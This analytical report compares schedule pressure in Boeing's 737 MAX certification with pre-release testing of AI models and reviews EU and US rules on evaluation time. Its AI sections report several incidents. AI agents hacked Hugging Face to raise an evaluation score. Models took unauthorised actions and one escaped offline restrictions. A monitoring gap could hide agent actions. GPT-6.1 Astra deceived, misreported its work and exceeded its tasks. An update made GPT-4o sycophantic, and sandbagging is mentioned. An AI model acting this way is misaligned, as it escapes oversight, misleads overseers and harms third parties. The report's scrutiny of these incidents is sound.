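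Extra routine flying would probably not have revealed the fault. Suppose an average of 100 MAX aircraft each flew 250 hours a month during the 17 months of service before the first crash, for a total of 425,000 hours. If the sensor fault occurred once in that time, another 3,000 hours of test flying would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of encountering it. A simulator test that deliberately failed the sensor, with the redesigned MCAS and pilots who had not been told about it, would have been far better and taken much less time.

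Boeing's assumptions about pilots made such a test seem less necessary. It expected crews to deal with an MCAS malfunction even though most of them did not know the system existed. The ten-second result appeared in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, so Boeing had not lost track of it. Taking it seriously would have strengthened the case for simulator training, which Boeing had a financial reason to avoid.

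Boeing then did not fully disclose the result, which kept it from people who might have judged it differently. At least four Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the result, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. Boeing said it was not required to share the documents.

Boeing was also slow to disclose a fault in an alert that tells pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree. It discovered in August 2017 that the alert did not work on most MAX aircraft, but planned to wait until it introduced the 737-10 in 2020 to correct the software on aircraft already in service. By the time of the Lion Air crash, it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. Boeing blamed its supplier, although it had tested the software itself in July 2015 and missed the problem.

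The FAA's review was fragmented too. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in February 2021 that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. The inspector general also criticised poor communication, and guidance that dealt poorly with new technology in existing models. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports the inspector general's conclusion that "much work remains". These weaknesses could have hidden the MCAS problem even in a programme with no fixed delivery date.

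Some of the clearest evidence of schedule pressure comes from the factory. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 plant in Renton, warned that tired staff and late parts were endangering quality. He later recommended a temporary halt, but Boeing did not slow production. The committee found no evidence that the problems he described contributed to either crash.

### Replies from Boeing and the FAA

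Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee in October 2019 that the company faced competitive pressure every day but that this pressure "never, never takes priority over safety". Boeing also maintained that its handling of MCAS had not broken any FAA regulation. An unfinished FAA review from February 2019 reached the same conclusion, and the inspector general later found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process.

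The House committee replied that when a compliant aircraft crashes twice in less than five months, the regulatory system itself is flawed. Boeing's defence also does not rule out schedule pressure, because a team can follow every required step and still let a deadline influence its judgement.

Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors and not to activate repeatedly, and in January 2020 it recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations from the Department of Transportation's inspector general, whose office still lists two as open. One of these asks the FAA to update its rule on changed products to deal with new technology and exceptions.

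### Surveys of "undue pressure"

Some Boeing employees act for the FAA under an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). They must represent the FAA's interests while Boeing pays them. Boeing surveyed them in November 2016, during the MAX's certification, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee.

More than 520 ODA members took part. Of those who responded, 39 per cent reported undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Among those who had felt pressure, 80 per cent had encountered it more than once. Their comments mentioned schedule pressure, heavy workloads and confusion between their two roles.

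The committee paraphrases the survey question inconsistently, writing variously that staff "perceived" undue pressure, that they believed they had "experienced" undue influence, and that they perceived "potential" undue pressure. The wording matters because an employee could notice potential pressure without anyone having tried to change a decision. The figure also depends on who replied. If half of those asked had not replied, and none of the non-respondents had felt any pressure, the share among all the staff asked would be about 20 per cent. Even that would be high for people whose job is to judge their own employer's work on the regulator's behalf.

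Muilenburg pointed out that 97 per cent of the respondents understood how to report undue pressure. This helps show whether Boeing had a working complaints procedure, but not how often pressure occurred. John Hamilton, then Boeing's chief engineer, said that managers received regular training on undue pressure and that the FAA had audited and accepted the company's response. In 2021 the Department of Transportation OIG nevertheless found that the ODA structure did not ensure adequate independence.

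In a February 2020 draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety organisation, 49 per cent of respondents believed that the agency would not address safety concerns, 43 per cent thought it delegated too much certification work, and 34 per cent said fear of retribution was one reason colleagues kept quiet. Such surveys can help a reviewer decide where to look, but they cannot show that pressure changed a particular test.

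### The 2020 act and its deadline

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act required fuller safety assessments and human factors evaluations, required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and prohibited their supervisors from interfering with ODA staff. The last two provisions addressed the incomplete disclosure and divided loyalties of the MAX programme. In a statement from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2021), its chair, Peter DeFazio, urged the FAA to implement the act "without delay".

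The act also set a deadline. From 27 December 2022, the FAA could not certify a new airliner type unless its cockpit had an alerting system that distinguished warnings, cautions and advisories and helped pilots decide what to deal with first. Such systems had been common on newly certified types since 1982, but the 737 had none. During the MAX's certification, the FAA had accepted Boeing's argument that adding one would be impractical and too expensive.

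The 737-7 and 737-10 were still uncertified as the deadline approached. The safety law that set it had given Boeing and the FAA a reason to finish certification quickly. If Boeing missed the deadline, it would have to redesign the cockpit or persuade Congress to change the law. A new cockpit would also make the variants less like the MAX aircraft airlines already flew, which could mean more pilot training.

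The FAA certified neither aircraft in time. In late December 2022 Congress lifted the restriction for both, but required additional safety equipment on the MAX family, including an enhanced angle-of-attack system. The certificates came 43 and almost 46 months after the original deadline. It is reassuring that the FAA was willing to let the date pass, but the deadline did not achieve its purpose of modernising the cockpit alerts.

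### Certification of the 737-7 and 737-10

A fault in the engine anti-ice system delayed both the 737-7 and the 737-10. Boeing asked the FAA to certify the 737-7 under an exemption and give it until 31 May 2026 to finish redesigning the system, according to Up in the Sky's *Opnieuw tegenvaller voor Boeing 737 MAX 7 en 10* (2025). Boeing withdrew the request after a panel came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight in January 2024. With the exemption, airlines could have received the 737-7 earlier, but crews would have had to manage a known fault.

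Stephanie Pope, Boeing's airliner chief, told FlightGlobal in mid-2025 that a solution was still taking "longer than anticipated". Alaska Airlines had once expected its first 737-10 in 2025, and then in mid-2026. By July 2025 it expected delivery in late 2026 or early 2027, according to FlightGlobal's *Alaska Airlines now expects first Boeing 737 Max 10 delivery*. Boeing was also seeking an exemption for a yaw damper, part of the stall-management system, that it said did not meet the stricter requirements. It prioritised the 737-7, which was slightly closer to certification, even though more customers wanted the 737-10.

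The FAA certified the 737-7 on 3 August 2026 with the updated anti-ice system. Boeing (2026) said it was preparing the first delivery with Southwest, to which it had made the training promise in 2011.

The FAA certified the 737-10 on 20 October. According to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10, deliveries to commence* (2026), the FAA had required improvements, including the enhanced angle-of-attack system, based on the 2020 act and on recommendations from US accident investigators. Jalopnik's *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery* mentioned a navigation software fault that Boeing and the FAA already knew about, but gave too little detail to judge how serious it was. KJZZ reported that Boeing expected the first deliveries in 2027. At the start of December 2026, both variants therefore have FAA certificates, although foreign airlines also need approval from their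 own regulators.

### Signs a reviewer can look for

A reviewer who suspects schedule pressure can ask for records that would exist in any well-run programme. Each sign in the table can have an innocent explanation, which the manufacturer should be able to document.

| Sign | What to ask for | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tests merged or dropped | The original plan, every deletion and who approved it | Another test covers the same condition |
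| Late design change without new analysis | The design version that each safety analysis covers | Engineers showed that the change could not affect the result |
| A closed finding reopened, or the same concern raised again | The reasons for closing it and any new evidence | A later test produced better data |
| Specialists overruled | Their written objection and the manager's answer | The manager had evidence they lacked |
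| A date announced before the results | The results that the date depends on | Customers need a provisional date for planning |

Late design changes are the easiest to check, because the reviewer only has to compare version dates. For MCAS, this comparison would have shown that the failure analysis was older than the March 2016 redesign. The reviewer could then have asked why nobody had repeated the analysis, without proving that anyone was in a hurry.

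Dropped tests are harder to interpret, because a shorter list may be more efficient, particularly for a derivative aircraft. The reviewer should ask which faults the dropped tests could have found. Cuts to regression tests deserve particular attention if the programme is still changing its software.

When someone raises a concern again, the reviewer should check whether the earlier answer still applies to the current design. Boeing staff asked about faulty sensors in 2015 and again in 2016. The redesign had made MCAS more powerful in between, so an answer that was adequate in 2015 might no longer have been.

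Disagreement between specialists and managers is normal, and the managers are sometimes right. The House committee reported that FAA managers had overruled the agency's experts on lightning protection for the Boeing 787, so a reviewer should look for overruled objections at both the regulator and the manufacturer. The warning sign is an objection that ends without a technical answer, or with an answer that cites only cost or the delivery date.

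A reviewer can learn most from an announced date when a test goes badly. Boeing's dates for the 737-7 and 737-10 moved as the anti-ice work took longer, which suggests that the schedule depended on resolving the fault. If a serious fault appears and the date stays the same, the reviewer should ask where the time for the repair came from. The manufacturer may have had spare weeks in the plan, or it may have taken time from the remaining tests.

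## Recognising schedule pressure in AI releases

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had invited staff that spring to a launch party for its new model, GPT-4o, before it had begun testing the model for catastrophic risks. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressed to hurry the tests to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders.

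GPT-4o's release was the first big use of OpenAI's preparedness framework, its rules for checking whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. OpenAI fitted the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. Many of them expected the model to pass, but were dismayed that the company treated its new procedure as an afterthought.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. An anonymous member of the preparedness team confirmed that the tests took a single week. He said this was enough time to complete them, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the company was rethinking its approach. Since both sides accept that the tests took a week, the dispute is over whether that was adequate.

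In the weeks before the launch, the team held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that testing could start as soon as the model arrived. But this preparation could not speed up the analysis that followed, and the team warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that the group would have limited time for it.

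OpenAI's leaders also agreed in April on a fallback. If the tests turned up anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This makes the party invitations look less damning, because a bad result could have changed the product even if the date stayed fixed. But the plan still depended on someone finding and recognising any problem within the week.

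Testing also took place outside that week. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside testers tried various snapshots of the model between early March and late June 2024. About ten weeks of that work came before the launch and more than six came after it. Some of the later testing may have covered multimedia features that OpenAI had not yet released to customers.

Former employees' complaints are weaker evidence about the GPT-4o launch. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates, but he left in February, before the GPT-4o tests.

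### The update withdrawn in April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, had reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its pre-launch checks did not test for it. The company trusted the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, and later admitted that this was "the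 wrong call".

The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's account does not mention a deadline, so the case is not good evidence of schedule pressure. It does show that OpenAI discounted a warning from its testers because a measure of customer satisfaction looked good. The problem became clear within two days of ordinary use after the rollout, which suggests that the A/B test measured the wrong thing, however long it ran. Extra days before launch would have helped only if someone had used them to follow up the testers' unease.

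OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch, even if the evidence was a matter of judgement and the A/B results were good. It had previously used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches.

### Late reports and hurried tests

A test report is of little use to outsiders who must judge a release if the developer publishes it afterwards. OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card in August 2024, about three months after the launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing the first version as experimental, and published its model card about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model. A late report does not prove that the tests were late, because reports take time to write. But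 the companies themselves chose the labels that excused them from reporting, so a reviewer should ask who applied the label and when.

Developers rarely admit to time pressure directly. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4.6, saying that staff who were short of time had used the model to debug tests and analyse the results. The company expected development timelines to remain compressed, and said it was working on ways to reduce the risk of relying on the model for this work.

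Schedule pressure matters more when test results are inconclusive, because a deadline can influence people's judgement but not the score of a properly run test. Opus 4.6's scores had roughly reached the level at which Anthropic could no longer easily rule out that the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could fully do that job with current or near-future agent software, although some thought it could with sufficiently powerful software. Anthropic's account contains no sign that a deadline influenced these judgements.

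Anthropic also wrote a report on the risk of Opus 4.6 sabotaging work, to avoid depending on such judgements alone. It published the report shortly after the launch, so outsiders could not challenge it before customers had the model.

*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, complained that Anthropic was releasing models a month or two apart and giving outside testers only days. The reviewer still expected that proper testing would have supported the release.

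### Policies that take rivals into account

Some developers' safety policies openly allow competition to affect a release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and determine that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

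Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to have a similar exception. A footnote in the 2024 version said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic's pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards was therefore never quite unconditional, and the company dropped it in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

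OpenAI's clause depends on a rival's release, which outsiders can usually observe, while Anthropic's depends on the size of its own lead, which is much harder to establish. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. If a few months do not count as a significant lead, perhaps no company will ever meet the condition for pausing.

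Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this rivalry to the prisoner's dilemma. All the companies might be better off if everyone slowed down, but each fears losing ground if it slows alone. The best argument for the clauses is that once a rival has released a dangerous model, a careful company that holds back a similar one may prevent little harm and lose influence over what happens next. But a second dangerous model can still add to the harm, for example by giving attackers a tool with different weaknesses. And if every developer has such a clause, the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest.

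In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial competition can lower standards, but argues that it can also raise them, because recruits and customers reward safer practices, which rivals then copy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that the same strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well.

The clauses concern safeguards and pauses. They do not directly shorten any test, but they might allow a release to go ahead despite a test result that would once have stopped it.

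### Pauses and a shelved release in 2026

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced several decisions that ran against commercial pressure. Only one followed directly from pre-release test results.

| Decision | Cause | Length | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training (announced August) | Incident during a cyber evaluation | Two weeks, longer for its largest planned run | Training time |
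| Anthropic pauses some training and halts external cyber evaluations (announced August) | Incidents during evaluations | Several weeks for the training | Training time and test evidence |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models (September) | Incident during training | Until 1 October | "Real competitive cost", according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Internal test results | No new date given | The planned October launch |
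| Anthropic delays training its next model (November) | Higher standards, no incident | At least six weeks | "Costly delays", according to Amodei |

OpenAI's first pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's agents had attacked it to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the pause lasted two weeks and that the largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI still began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the pause may have delayed a major launch but did not prevent one.

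Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In one, Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that the company halted external cyber evaluations. The halt protected outsiders from badly contained tests but also cut off evidence about what the models could do. Anthropic later released updates to its Mythos and Fable models. A reviewer should ask whether it completed the halted evaluations before those releases.

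On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was meant to train offline got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

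According to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. That condition had no date, which is a good sign, but OpenAI itself decided when it was met. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then, OpenAI had blocked internet access and used teams of AI agents to look for ways out.

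Later in October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported that in a pilot review earlier in the year they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, described the September pause as a real competitive cost. This is plausible, but an 11-day gap in training does not translate easily into lost sales.

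The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a test result can still stop a release. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. OpenAI had to weigh this unauthorised behaviour against the model's greater persistence with difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said Astra "didn't quite meet the bar".

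The incident of 20 September involved a different model, so it did not directly cause this decision, though it may have made OpenAI's leaders more cautious. OpenAI also had a reason to appear careful, because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. But its developer conference was on that same day, an awkward time to withdraw a product. The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was already on the market, so OpenAI gave up only an improvement. The decision also fits OpenAI's 2025 promise to treat deception as a reason to block a launch.

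On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had moved early training of its next frontier model from November to January. It also paused the general release of new advanced models (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei said no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. Anthropic had raised its safety and security standards and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. He could extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

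Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead, so the cost could be considerable. Anthropic's share price is a poor guide to that cost because AI stocks were falling more widely. The company reached a value of $2 trillion on its first day of trading, 19 November, and had fallen to about $1.3 trillion by the time of the announcement.

These cases show that a developer can stop for safety reasons while under commercial pressure. They are weaker evidence about whether ordinary pre-release testing gets enough time, because a company could respond well to an emergency, such as by pausing training after a break-in, and still rush its routine tests.

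### Telling pressure from efficiency

Developers often attribute shorter test periods to automation, and a reviewer can check this with arithmetic. Suppose a developer's last evaluation took 20 working days: 12 to run the tests, six to read the results and two to decide. The next one takes eight days. If automation cut the running time from 12 days to two, and reading and deciding took as long as before, the total would be ten days. Faster test runs therefore account for ten of the 12 days saved. The other two came from reading or deciding, and the developer should be able to explain how. If AI now does some of the reading, the reviewer should ask how often people check its work.

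A reviewer can compare the scope of the tests in the same way, using the lists of tests for the old and new models and the hours that people spent on elicitation and on reading transcripts. The Financial Times's sources complained that OpenAI's tests had become less thorough as well as shorter, and faster software would not explain the loss of thoroughness. Tests can also become less informative when the list stays the same. Opus 4.6 scored about 100 per cent on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and Anthropic said that its existing cyber tests could no longer track progress. Running them again on a stronger model would keep the scope the same but reveal almost nothing.

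The easiest time to judge whether a bad result could still delay a release is before the results arrive. The developer should be able to name a result that would stop the release and show what it would do next. Reasonable plans include a tested fallback version, like the one OpenAI had for GPT-4o, or spare days in the schedule. If the last results are due the evening before the launch, even a sincere promise to delay is hard to keep, because nobody has time to work out what a surprising result means. Anthropic has announced a 14-day wait before it uses newly trained models to research future ones. The wait will be more useful if staff test the model during it and can extend it.

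The power to stop a release usually lies inside the company. For GPT-4o, the Safety Advisory Group could only advise. For Opus 4.6, an internal team reviewed and criticised the capability report, but the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided which safeguards the model required. A chief executive also answers for revenue, so it matters whether anyone else can refuse a release. Past refusals are better evidence of this than an organisation chart. OpenAI can now point to GPT-6.1 Astra, where its final decision agreed with its safety staff's findings. A case in which the commercial side gave way to the safety staff's objections would be even stronger evidence.

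The reviewer should match the dates and version names in the test records against the released model. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6 and counted the highest score that any of them achieved on tests of dangerous capabilities. This cautious approach makes underestimating the final version less likely. For tests of behaviour, the equivalent would be to count the worst result until someone shows that later training fixed the problem. The reviewer should look for mismatches like the one in the 737 MAX programme, where Boeing changed MCAS and did not repeat the failure analysis. An AI developer that retrains a model after safety testing should be able to say which tests it repeated and why it considered the others still valid.

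## What current rules say about evaluation time

The EU's voluntary code of practice for AI developers gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of evaluation time, and a US executive order of June 2026 provides for "up to 30 days" under a voluntary scheme. The two periods are about equally long, since 30 calendar days contain 20 to 22 business days, but neither is a binding minimum.

### The EU's 20 business days

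The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, but it doesn't specify how many days this should take. The code of practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to comply. Under Appendix 3.4 of its *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers who sign the code commit to giving evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. How much time is enough depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. The appendix gives the example that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods.

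This wording makes the figure a benchmark. "Most" allows for exceptions, which could be shorter for a familiar automated test or longer for a new kind of experiment. Signatories commit to giving appropriate time, so one could give evaluators 12 days and argue that the work needed no more. It would have to justify that choice under the code's instruction to interpret its terms in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce risk, so a launch date would be a poor reason.

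The drafters could have made the 20 days a firm requirement, as the chapter sets firm deadlines elsewhere. For example, a signatory must confirm its safety framework, the document describing how it manages risks, at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. That deadline applies only to the framework, so it doesn't guarantee anyone two weeks with the finished model.

The appendix also does not specify when the 20 days begin, which version of the model the evaluators must have, or whether the period covers one evaluation or all of them. The chapter names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. If evaluating each risk took 20 business days, four teams working in parallel would finish in 20, while a single team would need 80. It is more natural to read the period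 as covering one evaluation, because the appendix ties the time to the particular risk and method, but it does not require a developer to hire four teams.

Appendix 3.4 provides time for whoever conducts the evaluations, including the developer's own staff. Under Appendix 3.5, independent external evaluators must also get adequate time, access and information. A developer that spent 20 days on its own tests but gave external evaluators five could therefore not use the 20 days to justify the five. The code also calls for adequate computing power, staff and engineering support.

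### When the code does not require outside testing

Signatories do not need an external evaluation for a "similarly safe or safer" model. Under the chapter's Appendix 2, the developer compares the new model with a reference model whose risks it has reason to consider acceptable. The new model must not create a materially different way of causing harm. It must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from small increases that do not materially raise the risk. It must also have no other known difference that would raise the risk.

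A smaller, cheaper version of an existing flagship could easily qualify. A new flagship normally should not, because it usually scores higher than the last one. But the developer compares the models separately for each risk, so a model that is better at hacking but not at biology could need outside testing only for cyber risk.

The weak point is that the developer judges its own model, partly on benchmarks that are quick to run. If poor elicitation or deliberate underperformance lowers the new model's scores, the developer could skip the longer tests that might have exposed the problem. The code reduces this danger by requiring a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement errors. It is more lenient about reference models. A model that was on the market before the code came out can serve as one without the code's full risk assessment, if the developer knows enough about it and has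 no other grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. If a reference model later loses that status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the skipped assessments.

A signatory may also go without external evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. This second 20-day period is for finding evaluators, not for testing.

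### Who signed, and what the Commission can enforce

The European Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which covers test time. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list, although the Commission warns that new signatures may take time to appear. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Euronews (2025) reported.

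A company that refuses to sign is still bound by the Act and must show by other means that it meets the same legal duties, but it has made no promise about 20 days.

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But unlike aircraft makers, who need a certificate, developers do not need the Commission's approval before a release, so these powers are better suited to correcting a bad release than to extending a test.

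The Commission enforces the Act, not the code, so a developer that allowed only 12 days would not break the law for that reason alone. The Commission would have to show that the evaluation was inadequate. The 20-day example would probably help it do so, particularly against a company that had signed the code.

Enforcement also takes staff. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people, and wrote that staff at its AI Office constantly faced urgent deadlines. They had drafted the chapter for about five to 15 companies. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the drafters cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years. The Commission could not look closely at the test period of each of those models unless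 it raised the threshold or concentrated on the most capable ones.

### The CAISI agreements

In the United States, CAISI's May 2026 agreements with AI developers cover joint research and tests before and after release, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, an announcement by CAISI's parent institute, NIST. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings. The announcement doesn't mention a test length, a start date or a right for CAISI to delay a release, though the agreements themselves may be more specific.

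CAISI's resources limit what it can do in the time it gets. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, so outsiders could not learn from its reports how long its tests took. The White House also planned to take three of its senior officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Congress has not given the centre permanent legal standing, as Tom's Hardware noted in May, although some members had drafted bills to do so.

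### The 30 days in Executive Order 14409

The June order, Executive Order 14409, provides for access of up to 30 days before the date on which the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). These partners are organisations that get the model early, and the developer and the government choose them together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Press reports often omit both the "up to" and the partners. The Next Web, for example, wrote that the order asked companies to submit models for review "30 days before release".

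Suppose a developer plans to give its model to trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. The government's window would open on 1 September at the earliest, and if the government kept its access, it could have 61 days before the public release. Under the popular reading, the window would open only on 2 October, a day after the trusted partners received the model. The order does not specify how to count the days if a developer releases the model to everyone at once.

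The order sets a maximum of 30 days, so a developer could offer three and still comply. The limit seems to have come more from bargaining than from an estimate of how long tests take. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The scheme covers only models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. A model dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside it, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The developer first asks the government whether its model qualifies, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting other officials. The order does not specify whether the time this takes comes out of the 30 days. If the developer counts it,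 a ten-day decision leaves 20 days for the rest of the work.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement because the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors, but acknowledges that this would take more time. With a 30-day ceiling, the extra work would have to fit within the existing window or start earlier.

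The order gave agencies 60 days to write the framework, so it was due on 1 August. A White House official said the agencies had finished by the deadline and were discussing next steps, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The tests measure, before a model is released, how well it can carry out cyber attacks, and developers can decline to take part. The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, so outsiders could not check whether it repeats the 30-day maximum, shortens it or defines more precisely when the period starts.

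The order rules out mandatory licensing, but the government has other ways to influence releases. It requested the limited preview of GPT-5.6. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that the government also blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. A developer may therefore find it hard to refuse a request for more test time.

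### When the United States wanted to test first

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which relayed a Politico report. A senior US official said the government wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners got access. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

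The UK institute had not received Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to a group of US organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had twice declined to submit a model within a month. The request may explain this, but Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no reason. The US official claimed that the policy had been to test every new frontier model in the US first. Yet the UK institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the US finished its tests early enough to allow this or the policy was less strict than he suggested.

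When evaluators test in sequence, the first can use up most of the second's time. Suppose a developer has a version ready for outside testing on a Monday, six weeks before release. If both governments start at once, each can have 30 business days. If US agencies go first and use a full 30 calendar days, they finish on the Tuesday of the fifth week, and the UK institute has eight business days left. To give the institute 20 business days, the developer would need the version ready 58 days before release, more than eight weeks. Any time the US agencies spent securing their own systems would add to that.

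Going second would probably give the British a version closer to the final one, and would let them concentrate on gaps in the American tests if the US agencies shared their results. Neither advantage would be worth much if only a day or two remained.

The US government reversed the request within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that American developers could again share models with the UK institute before release. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the change the next day. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quotes his answer when asked how durable it was, which was that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The reports don't specify how many days of access the institute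 will get, so it must still negotiate its time with each developer.

### State laws, AEF-1 and a comparison

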